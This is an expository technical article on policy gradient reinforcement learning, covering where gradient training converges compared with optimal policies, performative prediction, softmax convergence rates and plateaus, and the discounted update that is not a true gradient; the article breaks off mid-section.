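# What Gradient Training Pushes a Policy Toward: Stationary Points Versus Optimal Policies

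## Policies, gradients and stationary points

Gradient training, the usual way of fitting a machine-learning system to a task, changes the system's adjustable numbers, called parameters, in many small steps. Each step goes in a direction estimated from the latest data to raise some score. In reinforcement learning, where a system chooses actions, the score is reward. People often predict how such a system will behave by working out which behaviour would earn the most reward and expecting training to arrive at it. That prediction needs a further assumption, because training only follows a formula for changing parameters. It settles where the formula gives an average change of zero, or it drifts toward some limit, and neither has to be the behaviour with the highest reward.

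### Policies and objectives

A policy is a rule, set by parameters θ, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The symbol π(a | s; θ) stands for the probability of action a in state s. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, use the standard setting for such rules, the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

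G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate reward. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, and the training is myopic. The objective J(θ) is the expected return of the policy with parameters θ. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Gradient ascent repeats one step:

θ ← θ + η∇J(θ)

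The gradient ∇J(θ) collects the derivatives of J with respect to each parameter and points in the direction of steepest increase. The learning rate η scales the step. If J is a loss, such as prediction error, the update subtracts the gradient instead of adding it, and the method is called gradient descent. Training programs rarely compute ∇J exactly. They estimate it from samples, which makes single steps noisy, so it is more useful to study the expected update, which is the average step at given parameters.

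### Where an update comes to rest

A stationary point is a setting of the parameters at which the expected update is zero. For true gradient ascent, J is flat there to first order. The point may be a local maximum, where J falls in every direction, a local minimum, where J rises in every direction, or a saddle point, where J rises in some directions and falls in others. The eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) usually distinguish the three cases, being all negative at a maximum, all positive at a minimum, and of mixed sign at a saddle point.

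The function J(x, y) = y² − x² has a saddle at the origin. Each step of gradient ascent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − 2η and y by 1 + 2η. A run that starts with y exactly zero converges to the origin, while every other run eventually moves away from it. A random start almost never has y exactly zero. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) builds on this idea to prove that gradient descent on a smooth loss, from a random start and with a small enough fixed step, reaches a local minimum or follows the loss down to minus infinity with probability one. The theorem requires the loss to curve strictly downward in some direction at every stationary point that isn't a local minimum. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) has a similar result for a method that changes one randomly chosen coordinate at a time.

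Training is therefore unlikely to end at a saddle. But it can still end at a poor local optimum, and it can stay near a saddle for a long time. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) notes that almost-sure convergence does not guarantee fast convergence. In the example above, if η = 0.01 and y starts at 10⁻⁹, y takes just over a thousand steps to reach 1.

For some update rules θ ← θ + ηg(θ), g is not the gradient of any objective J. These rules have no objective to maximize, so the useful distinction is between attracting rest points, which nearby runs approach, and repelling ones, which nearby runs leave. With one parameter and small steps, a rest point attracts if g has negative slope there and repels if the slope is positive. With two or more parameters, a run can also go in circles. For example, the rule g(x, y) = (−y, x) moves every point at right angles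 to the line joining it to the origin. This g cannot be the gradient of any objective, because the objective would have to rise all the way around a circle and still return to its starting value.

Some training runs also have no stationary point to reach. Suppose a policy has two actions, worth rewards of 1 and 0, and takes the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then the expected reward is J = p, and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is positive at every finite θ. Gradient ascent therefore increases θ without bound, and p approaches 1. The limit policy is optimal, but no finite θ expresses it. Agarwal and colleagues find the same behavior in softmax policies, which give each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its own parameter. The derivative is also small when p is near 0. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.001, so a policy that almost always takes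 the worse action changes very slowly, even though it is not at a stationary point.

### When the data depend on the parameters

Many objectives average a score over data, and often the parameters affect the data as well as the score. Write f(z, θ) for the score on a data point z, D(θ) for the distribution that z follows, and p(z; θ) for the probability that D(θ) gives to z. Then

J(θ) = E[f(z, θ)] = ∫ p(z; θ) f(z, θ) dz

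Since θ appears twice under the integral, the product rule gives two pieces, ∫ p ∇f dz and ∫ f ∇p dz. The first is already an average over the data. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p makes the second one an average as well:

∇J(θ) = E[∇f(z, θ)] + E[f(z, θ) ∇log p(z; θ)]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) uses this formula as a building block for systems that mix random and deterministic steps. The first term is the average change in score with the data held fixed, and a step along it fits the system better to the data it already receives. The second term multiplies each data point's score by the direction in parameter space that makes that point more common, so a step along it shifts the data toward points that score well.

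The sum is the full gradient, and the first term alone is the fixed-data gradient. A programmer can drop the second term deliberately with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when differentiating. More often the term is missing by default, because data reach the training program as stored numbers with no record of how earlier parameters influenced them, so the derivative through them is zero. Restoring the term requires knowing how the data distribution responds to θ, which developers seldom know when the response comes from people. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) treats the link from model parameters to data distribution as an unknown that the optimiser has to estimate.

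*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives a small example of what can go wrong when the gradient leaves the term out. The model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the loss is zθ, and z follows a normal distribution with mean a₁θ + a₀. Let a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0.5. The expected loss is then θ² + 0.5θ, which reaches its minimum of −0.0625 at θ = −0.25. The fixed-data gradient is the mean of z, θ + 0.5, which is zero at θ = −0.5. A run that starts at θ = 0 and takes small steps passes the optimum and stops at −0.5, where the expected loss is 0, the same as at the start. Because the mean of z is zero there, no change of θ lowers the expected loss on the current data. Moving back to −0.25 would lower it, but only by changing the data. If the developer retrains the model to completion on each new batch, θ jumps between 1 and −1 forever.

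Even where the two gradients are zero at the same point, training can reach that point by following one and move away from it by following the other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) considers a forecast θ of a quantity z whose mean is εθ, with squared error ½(z − θ)² as the loss. The full gradient is (1 − ε)²θ and the fixed-data gradient is (1 − ε)θ. Both are zero at θ = 0, the best forecast. But at ε = 2 they have opposite signs, so descent along the full gradient moves θ toward 0, while descent along the fixed-data gradient moves it away. For example, a forecast of 1 produces outcomes around 2. Fixed-data training moves the forecast up toward 2, which moves the outcomes toward 4, and the forecast keeps growing.

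Researchers in performative prediction, the study of predictors that change what they predict, call the two kinds of end point stable and optimal. A model is stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it brings about. It is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that that model brings about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that in general neither property implies the other.

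### REINFORCE and the policy gradient theorem

In reinforcement learning the second term does nearly all the work. Let a policy make a single choice, so that z is the chosen action a and f is its reward r(a). The reward depends on θ only through the action, so the first term is zero and what remains is

∇J(θ) = E[r(a) ∇log π(a; θ)]

This is a recipe. Sample an action, observe the reward, and shift the parameters toward making that action more likely, in proportion to the reward. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave such rules the name REINFORCE and wrote the step as

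Δθ = α(r − b) ∇log π(a; θ)

Here α is the learning rate and b is a baseline, such as a running average of past rewards, which must not depend on the action just sampled. The baseline doesn't change the average step, because probabilities sum to one and ∇log π therefore averages to zero, but it can reduce the noise. Williams proved that the average step is exactly α∇J when every parameter has the same learning rate. In the two-action policy from earlier, ∇log π equals 1 − p after the first action and −p after the second, so the average step is αp(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂). This average depends on the difference between the two rewards, although each trial produces only one of them.

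For a longer task, let z be a whole trajectory of states and actions, with ρ as the distribution of starting states:

p(z; θ) = ρ(s₀) π(a₀ | s₀; θ) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁; θ) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The factors ρ and P contain no θ, so their derivatives are zero and only the policy's own factors survive. Rewards that came before an action cannot depend on it, and they drop out of its term by the same argument as the baseline. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Then

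∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

This is the policy gradient theorem. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues prove it another way in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, by differentiating the value of a state and then repeatedly expanding the value of the next state. The key to the theorem's usefulness, they say, is that no term contains the derivative of how often the policy visits each state. Changing the policy does change which states it visits, but Q already includes this effect. An action that leads to high-value states has a high Q, so the update makes it more likely.

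A news feed may show a post that makes readers angry, and angry readers may click more the next day. If the return includes those later clicks, the policy gradient pushes the policy toward showing the post. The developers don't need a model of anger for this to happen. Schulman and colleagues note that the gradient can be estimated from sampled outcomes, even when the environment's dynamics are unknown or discontinuous. If the discount factor γ is zero or each episode ends at the first click, the return excludes the next day's clicks, so they no longer reinforce showing the post, even though it still makes readers angry.

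All of this assumes that ρ, P and r do not depend on θ. Williams acknowledges tacitly assuming throughout that the environment draws its inputs and rewards from fixed distributions. The assumption fails if other people study the deployed policy and adapt to it, as opponents in a game or customers of a bank might. The transition probabilities then become P(s′ | s, a; θ), and the full gradient gains a term in ∇log P, plus a term in ∇r if the rewards also change. Ordinary REINFORCE omits both terms, so it accounts for the effect of θ on the policy's sampled actions but treats the environment's response to the policy as fixed data. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this situation and gives an example in which a policy that is best for the environment it has produced receives less reward than another policy would.

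### Incentives of an optimal policy

Incentive analysis usually starts with the optimal policy. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram. This is a graph with a node for the decision, one or more nodes for the utility to maximise, other nodes for the rest of the world, and arrows for causal influence. In the paper's recommender example, the choice of posts influences the user's opinions, posts and opinions both influence clicks, and clicks are the utility.

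Everitt and colleagues then define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, expected utility changes when the decision can affect utility only through X, with its other effects left at their ordinary values. Such an incentive is possible in a diagram exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility, and the user's opinions lie on such a path. To remove the link from changed opinions to utility, they propose rewarding the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user.

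The method needs only the diagram's arrows, so a designer can apply it before anyone has built the system or measured anything. But the arrows don't show how strong an incentive is, or which of two incentives would outweigh the other. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) add in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another, so a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish that one exists. They also expect such goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them.

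A claim about "every optimal policy" may not hold for a trained system, however. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) aims for incentives to be predictive of agent behaviour, and they are if training ends at an optimal policy for the problem in the diagram. Training may end elsewhere because the expected update lacks the term that carries the effect, the run stops at a local maximum, or the policy tries the relevant action too rarely to learn from it. The prediction can also fail in the opposite direction, since a suboptimal recommender may change its users' opinions as a by-product even when no optimal one would.

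### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for describing this gap. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given ample capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner actually performs the behaviour. Causal influence diagrams concern the incentives that are present. Whether an incentive is hidden or revealed also depends on the learning algorithm, so this can change even when the performance measure stays the same.

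The title's other term, auto-induced distributional shift, means a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. Suppose a recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. If some kinds of user are harder to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive them away, because that would raise accuracy. A myopic learner has no access to the effect of its choices on who comes back, so the incentive stays hidden. An outer loop, a slower process that selects among learners by their results, can reveal it. Krueger and colleagues found this with population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst performers in a group of learners with copies of the best. Even then, the system may not pursue the incentive if it is too hard to work out which posts repel which users.

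Developers often hide incentives deliberately. A familiar example from Krueger and colleagues is the test set in ordinary supervised learning. A model would score better by memorising the test answers, so developers keep those answers away from it. But hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour, which can still occur by accident. It is also difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden or the learner was too weak to act on it, so Krueger and colleagues test for the difference in environments so simple that a learner should act on any revealed incentive.

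To judge a training set-up, we need to know which effects of the parameters the expected update includes, where repeated updates end, and whether that end point is the policy with the highest expected reward. Knowing the first does not tell us the other two. In the squared-error forecast above, the fixed-data update omits the same term for every value of ε, but with small steps it converges to the optimum when ε is below 1 and diverges from it when ε is above 1.

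## Softmax policy gradient on small decision problems

Gradient training comes closest to what optimal-policy analysis predicts when the policy is a table. A tabular softmax policy has a separate parameter θ(s, a) for every action in every state, so it can approximate any policy arbitrarily closely. Under certain conditions, gradient ascent on the expected return with exact gradients approaches an optimal policy, but this guarantee gives no useful bound on training time.

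### Why exact gradients reach the optimum

Expected return is not a concave function of the policy, so a point where its gradient is zero need not be a maximum. Suppose a task has two steps and gives a reward of 1 only if the policy takes the right action at both. If the probabilities of the right actions are p and q, the expected return is J = pq. J is 0 at p = q = 0 and 1 at p = q = 1. A concave function with these values would be at least ½ at the midpoint, but J is ¼ there. The derivatives of J with respect to p and q are q and p. Both are zero at p = q = 0, so that policy is a stationary point even though it has the lowest possible return.

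Agarwal and colleagues deal with this problem through gradient domination, a property that ties the size of the gradient to the distance from the optimum. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s, and let A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) be the advantage of action a, which is what the policy would gain by taking a once and then continuing as before. The shortfall of the current policy is an average of its advantages:

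J* − J = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here s ranges over the states that an optimal policy visits, and a is the action that the optimal policy takes there. If the shortfall is positive, at least one of these states has an action with a positive advantage. If the current policy also visits that state, moving probability to that action increases J, so the policy is not at a stationary point.

The argument works only if the current policy visits the states that matter. In the two-step task, a policy with p = 0 never reaches the second step, so changing q has no effect. A common remedy is to start training episodes in many different states. If half of the episodes start at the second step, the training objective becomes ½pq + ½q. Its derivative with respect to q is ½p + ½, which is always positive, so q rises. The derivative with respect to p is then positive too. Agarwal and colleagues measure coverage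 by the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often training starts there. Their bound on the shortfall grows with this ratio. Some policy is optimal from every starting state at once, so it remains optimal when the starting states change.

Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, reach a similar conclusion through policy iteration, an older method that computes the value of every action under the current policy and then switches to the best action in each state. They prove that every stationary point is optimal if the policy class always contains the policy produced by this switch, the one-step problem of choosing the switch has no suboptimal stationary points, and the starting states cover those that an optimal policy visits. The class of all stochastic policies on a finite problem meets the first two conditions.

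The softmax function adds a difficulty. Its gradient is

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s. This product can be small because the policy rarely visits the state, because it rarely takes the action, or because the action has little advantage. Only a lack of advantage suggests that the policy is good.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that training nevertheless approaches the optimal value in every state. They assume exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, a positive starting probability for every state, and a learning rate of at most (1 − γ)³/8. Under these conditions, no state's value falls from one step to the next, so each value approaches a limit. They then suppose that some action still has a positive advantage in the limit, and derive a contradiction from how the parameters would have to grow.

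A softmax policy with finite parameters gives every action a positive probability. If training also starts in every state, the gradient can be zero only when every action in every state has zero advantage, meaning the choice of action makes no difference. Any problem where the choice matters has no finite stationary point, and its optimum is a limit policy, as with the earlier two-action policy.

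Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, work out how fast this happens. In a bandit problem, which has one state and a single choice, a learning rate of 0.4 keeps the shortfall after t steps below

5 / (c²t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any time during training. This is an O(1/t) rate, so halving the bound takes twice as many steps. A matching lower bound shows that the rate cannot be improved: the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best actions. If training starts with equal probabilities for K actions, the probability of the best action only rises, so c is 1/K. From other starts, c can be much smaller. Mei and colleagues also prove an O(1/t) rate for problems with many states, again with a constant that depends on the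 lowest probability of an optimal action.

They also show that the condition on starting states cannot simply be dropped. If training never starts in a state and no other state leads to it, the gradient for that state is zero and its parameters never change. They leave open whether the condition is necessary when the states are connected.

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) studies a different method, in which a model trains on its own samples weighted by reward. In softmax bandits, this method also converges to the optimal policy, on two distinct time scales.

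### A plateau with three actions

The constant c can dominate the training time even in a very small problem. Consider a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and a policy that starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The expected reward is J = 0.892. The gradient for each action's parameter is π(a)(r(a) − J):

| Action | Reward | Probability | r(a) − J | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.0011 |
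| Second best | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.0078 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.01 | −0.892 | −0.0089 |

The best action has over 13 times the advantage of the second best, but the policy takes the second best 98 times as often. The second-best action's parameter therefore rises about seven times as fast as the best action's. Since softmax probabilities depend only on differences between parameters, training at first lowers the probability of the best action and raises that of the second best.

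The second-best action is above average here only because the policy still takes the worthless action one time in a hundred. As training removes the worthless action, this advantage disappears. For three actions, Mei and colleagues prove that the best action's probability can only rise once it exceeds the worst action's probability by a factor of

(r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

In this example the factor is 4.5. With a learning rate of 0.4, the best action's probability falls from 0.01 to just under 0.006 over roughly the first 1,200 steps, and doesn't reach one half until about step 5,000. For most of that time the expected reward is very close to 0.9, so a developer watching the reward curve could easily conclude that training had finished.

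Mei and colleagues ran a similar example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to leave the region around the second-best action.

Training eventually moves away from the policy that always takes the second-best action, as it would from a saddle point, but much more slowly. At the saddle of y² − x², each step multiplied y by a fixed factor. Here, once the worst action is negligible, a small probability x of the best action grows by about 2ηΔx² per step. The x is squared because the action's effect on the gradient is proportional to how often the policy takes it, and because softmax probabilities change little when they are near zero. With η = 0.4 and Δ = 0.1, escape takes about 12.5/x steps, which is 12,500 steps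 from x = 0.001 and 12.5 billion from x = 10⁻⁹.

### Long chains and exponential delays

Problems with many states can have much longer plateaus, because a reward may depend on a whole sequence of actions. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in most of them. Every episode starts at one end, and the only reward is at the other. They set the discount factor to H/(H + 1), which is high enough for the distant reward to matter. If a policy gives the forward action a probability below ¼ in every state, the gradient of its expected return is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for large enough H. At H = 1,000, this is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹, even though the policy's return is at least 125 below the optimum.

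These policies are not stationary points, but no practical computation could distinguish them from stationary points. Results about escaping saddle points help little, because many of the higher derivatives in the chain are also exponentially small. Algorithms that deliberately seek out rarely visited states can solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially, so the difficulty comes from following the gradient and not from the task itself.

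In the chain, one can blame the starting state, since the policy almost never reaches the reward. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, remove this explanation. They start training in every state with equal probability, start the policy with equal probabilities for all actions, and use exact gradients. Even so, they construct problems with at most three actions per state in which training needs at least

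(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where rewards lie between −1 and 1. Here |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result holds for γ above 0.96 and a sufficiently large number of states. Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count, the exponent itself grows exponentially with the length of the task.

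Their construction repeats the mechanism of the three-action example. The important states form a chain. In each of them, one action gives no immediate reward but leads to a return close to 1 if the policy also takes the right actions in the states that follow. The other actions give about 0.5 immediately. Early in training, the policy seldom takes those later actions, so the delayed-reward action is worse than average, and its probability falls until the policy has learned the right action two places further along the chain. By then the probability is so small that recovery takes a very long time, and meanwhile the probabilities of the best actions fall in the states that depend on this one.

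Up to a constant, each state takes at least t^1.5 steps to learn, where t is the number of steps taken by the state two places earlier in the order of learning. If the first state takes 1,000 steps, then, ignoring the constant, every second state after it takes at least about 32,000, 5.6 million, and 13 billion steps. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes both the convergence theorem and this lower bound among the basic results on softmax policy gradient.

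One remedy for tasks with a fixed number H of decisions is to train the last decision first and work backward, so that the later decisions are already nearly optimal when each earlier one is trained. Klein, Weissmann and Döring (2023), in *Beyond Stationarity*, give an upper bound on the work that grows with H³ for this method, compared with H⁵ for training all the decisions at once. These are only upper bounds, but the backward order was also faster in a small simulation with five decisions.

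### What regularisation repairs

Another remedy is to change the objective so that near-zero probabilities become costly. Entropy regularisation adds τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. In a bandit the new objective is

E[r(a) − τ log π(a)]

The coefficient τ is called the temperature. The extra term acts as a bonus for rare actions. At the start of the three-action example with τ = 0.1, it adds 0.46 to the value of the best action and only 0.002 to that of the second best. The gradient becomes 0.0056 for the best action and −0.0011 for the second best, so training moves toward the best action from the first step.

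Entropy also gives the problem a finite stationary point. As Mei and colleagues explain, the regularised optimum gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), which a softmax policy can represent exactly with parameters r(a)/τ. They prove that training approaches this policy at an exponential rate, where plain policy gradient manages only O(1/t). The price is that the new end point is not the policy with the highest expected reward. For rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, it is:

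| Temperature τ | Best | Second best | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00003 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.00 |

At τ = 1, the regularised optimum earns less than the policy did before training. Lower temperatures reduce this bias but weaken the guarantee on speed, which depends on the smallest action probability. Mei and colleagues suggest training with entropy first and then switching it off, so that plain policy gradient starts with the best action already the most probable. However, their bound on the length of the first stage grows like e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and more than 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01. They also try lowering the temperature gradually, but have only partial results.

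Agarwal and colleagues use a harsher penalty, the log barrier, which adds a multiple λ of the average of log π(a | s) over all states and actions. The log barrier goes to minus infinity as any probability goes to zero, whereas entropy is bounded. At any point where the regularised gradient is small enough, every action with a positive advantage has at least half the probability that a uniform policy would give it. Such a point is nearly optimal, with a shortfall proportional to λ and to the mismatch between the starting states and the states an optimal policy visits. Training reaches it in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. Higher accuracy requires a smaller λ and more steps.

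*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves that exponential convergence with entropy regularisation also holds for continuous states and actions when the softmax parameters are weights on a set of features. The proof assumes that the features can express the regularised value of every action, up to a term that depends only on the state. It covers gradient flow, an idealised gradient ascent with infinitely small steps. The result is for the regularised objective, so the bias from the entropy term remains.

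### What sampling noise changes

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows that estimating the gradient from sampled actions can reverse the ranking of training methods. The paper studies plain softmax policy gradient and the natural policy gradient, which rescales the update so that it no longer shrinks with the action's probability. With exact gradients in a bandit, the natural update adds ηr(a) to each action's parameter. In the three-action example, it raises the best action's probability to one half in about 115 steps at η = 0.4, compared with 5,000 for the plain update.

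With sampling, the program observes only the reward of the action it took. To keep the average update correct, it divides that reward by the action's probability and treats the other rewards as zero. When all rewards are positive, every sample makes the sampled action more likely, even if it is a poor one. In the three-action example, the policy samples the second-best action at first, which makes that action more likely to be sampled again. At η = 0.4, the probability that it never samples another action is about 94 per cent. In those runs, the policy converges to always choosing the second-best action.

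Plain policy gradient avoids this trap because its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. Mei and colleagues measure this difference with the committal rate. Suppose the policy samples the same action at every step, and the combined probability of all the other actions falls like 1/t^α. The committal rate is the exponent α. It is 1 for plain softmax policy gradient and infinite for the natural gradient, under which the probability of the other actions falls exponentially.

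The threshold is at 1. If the other actions have probability 1/t at step t, then the chance of missing them at every step from 2 to T is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/T) = 1/T

which goes to zero, so the policy eventually tries something else. If they have probability 1/t², the corresponding product approaches ½, and the policy may miss them forever. A committal rate of at most 1 for every suboptimal action is therefore necessary for certain convergence to the optimum. It is not sufficient, since a rule that never changes its parameters has a committal rate of zero.

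Mei and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of methods without outside information about which action is best, each method either converges no faster than O(1/t) or has some chance of missing the optimum. They suggest this is one reason popular methods related to the natural gradient, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), give different results with different random seeds. Running a fast method several times and keeping the best result makes failure less likely. They assume that each action's reward is fixed.

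Later work allows noisy rewards. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, prove that plain softmax policy gradient still converges to the best policy with probability one at a small constant learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant learning rate, whereas the earlier theorem required a rate below about 0.00007 in an example with four actions. In the 2025 paper's experiments, however, large learning rates led to longer plateaus, because the policy quickly put nearly all its probability on one action and its gradient was then small. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) also proves convergence without a limit on the learning rate, for a continuous-time version of the algorithm.

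These theorems describe the limit, which any actual run may stop far short of. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a bandit with many poor actions and two good ones whose rewards differ by a small gap Δ. Training starts with equal probabilities. The two good actions gain probability as the poor ones lose it, but noise makes their gains unequal. Unless the learning rate is at most of order Δ², the worse of the two has a substantial chance of holding nearly all the probability by the time the poor actions have almost none. The policy is then on the same kind of plateau as in the three-action example, even though starting from equal probabilities rules out such plateaus when gradients are exact. Over a very long run, the average loss per step remains of order Δ.

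With two actions, a learning rate slightly below Δ is enough to avoid this. With many actions, a gap of 0.01 may require a learning rate of around 0.0001. Lattimore proves the negative result for a continuous-time approximation, and simulations of the ordinary algorithm show the same behaviour. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore proves that if the learning rate is small enough, the total reward lost by the ordinary algorithm grows only slowly with the length of the run, though it is also inversely proportional to the learning rate. The same paper notes that other researchers found a small flaw in the 2024 proof of Mei, Zhong and colleagues, and that correcting it probably weakens their result on speed by some logarithmic factors.

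### A local optimum from a restricted policy class

So far, every policy could choose separately in every state. Most practical policies cannot, and this can create local optima that stop even exact gradient ascent. Suppose a policy makes two decisions in a row. Its input is the same both times, and it keeps no record of its first action. The reward is 2 if both actions are a, 1 if both are b, and 0 otherwise. The policy has a single adjustable probability p of choosing a, so

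J = 2p² + (1 − p)² = 3p² − 2p + 1

The derivative with respect to p is 6p − 2, which is negative below p = ⅓ and positive above it. From p = 0.3, training moves toward p = 0 and a reward of 1. From p = 0.4, it moves toward p = 1 and a reward of 2. The two starting policies earn almost the same reward, 0.67 and 0.68. The gradient is zero at exactly p = ⅓, so this softmax policy has a finite stationary point, which is the worst policy in the class.

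Always choosing b is a true local optimum. A policy that nearly always chooses b and occasionally tries a will usually try it only once in an episode, which lowers the reward from 1 to 0. It almost never receives the reward of 2. Smaller steps, exact gradients and longer training do not change this. An analysis of optimal policies would still predict that the system always chooses a.

The local optimum remains even if the policy can tell the first decision from the second. With separate probabilities p and q of choosing a, the expected reward is 3pq − p − q + 1, and both probabilities still fall if they start below ⅓. To remove the local optimum, the second choice needs to depend on the first action. The problem then has three states: the first decision, the second decision after a, and the second decision after b. If training starts some episodes in each state, the convergence theorem for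 tabular policies applies. The policy learns to follow a with a, and once it reliably does, choosing a first is worth about 2, compared with at most 1 for choosing b first.

Bhandari and Russo give a similar example with an ongoing task. A system can be on the left or on the right, and in each period it chooses where to be next. The penalty is 1 for staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and 2 for moving either way. With a discount factor above ½, the best policy always chooses right. But if the policy has to choose right with the same probability in both places, always choosing left is a local optimum, because a small probability of choosing right mostly produces a move to the right followed by a move back.

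Both examples show that training is not guaranteed to find the optimal policy just because the restricted class contains it. Bhandari and Russo also require the class to contain every policy that an improvement step would produce. Starting from "always left", such a step would give "stay where you are", which chooses left when on the left and right when on the right, and no policy with a single shared probability can do that. Some restricted classes satisfy the condition, such as threshold policies for deciding when to stop and accept an offer. For classes that satisfy it only approximately, Bhandari and Russo bound how far any stationary point can fall short of the optimum.

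## The discounted update that is not the gradient of any objective

Most of the updates in the previous section were the gradient of an objective, or a noisy estimate of one. Most implementations of policy gradient methods, however, leave a discount factor out of the policy gradient theorem's formula. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. They also give an example in which it drives training toward the worst possible policy.

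### The missing factor

The policy gradient theorem gives the true gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

The common update is

F(θ) = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

Both formulas discount rewards inside Q according to how long after the action they arrive. The outer factor γᵗ scales down a decision's whole contribution according to how late in the episode the decision comes. The discounted objective gives late decisions little weight because the rewards they affect also come late. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 has a weight of 0.0066 in the true gradient and 1 in the common update.

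Developers have reason to prefer the second formula because they usually care about the total reward over an episode and discount mainly because distant rewards make the estimates noisy. With the outer factor, a policy would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. The omission also follows from how training programs handle data. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how many programs store the states and actions of each run in a buffer and draw training batches from it uniformly, so step 500 counts as much as step 0.

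*Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) showed that several popular algorithms for discounted rewards give biased gradient estimates, contrary to their inventors' claims. It argued that the bias made the algorithms more suitable for maximising average reward, but left open whether the common update was the exact gradient of some other objective.

### Why no objective exists

A smooth update rule F can be the gradient of some objective J only if its Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives, is symmetric. For example, the derivative of F's first component with respect to θ₂ must equal the derivative of its second component with respect to θ₁, because both are second derivatives of J and the order of differentiation makes no difference.

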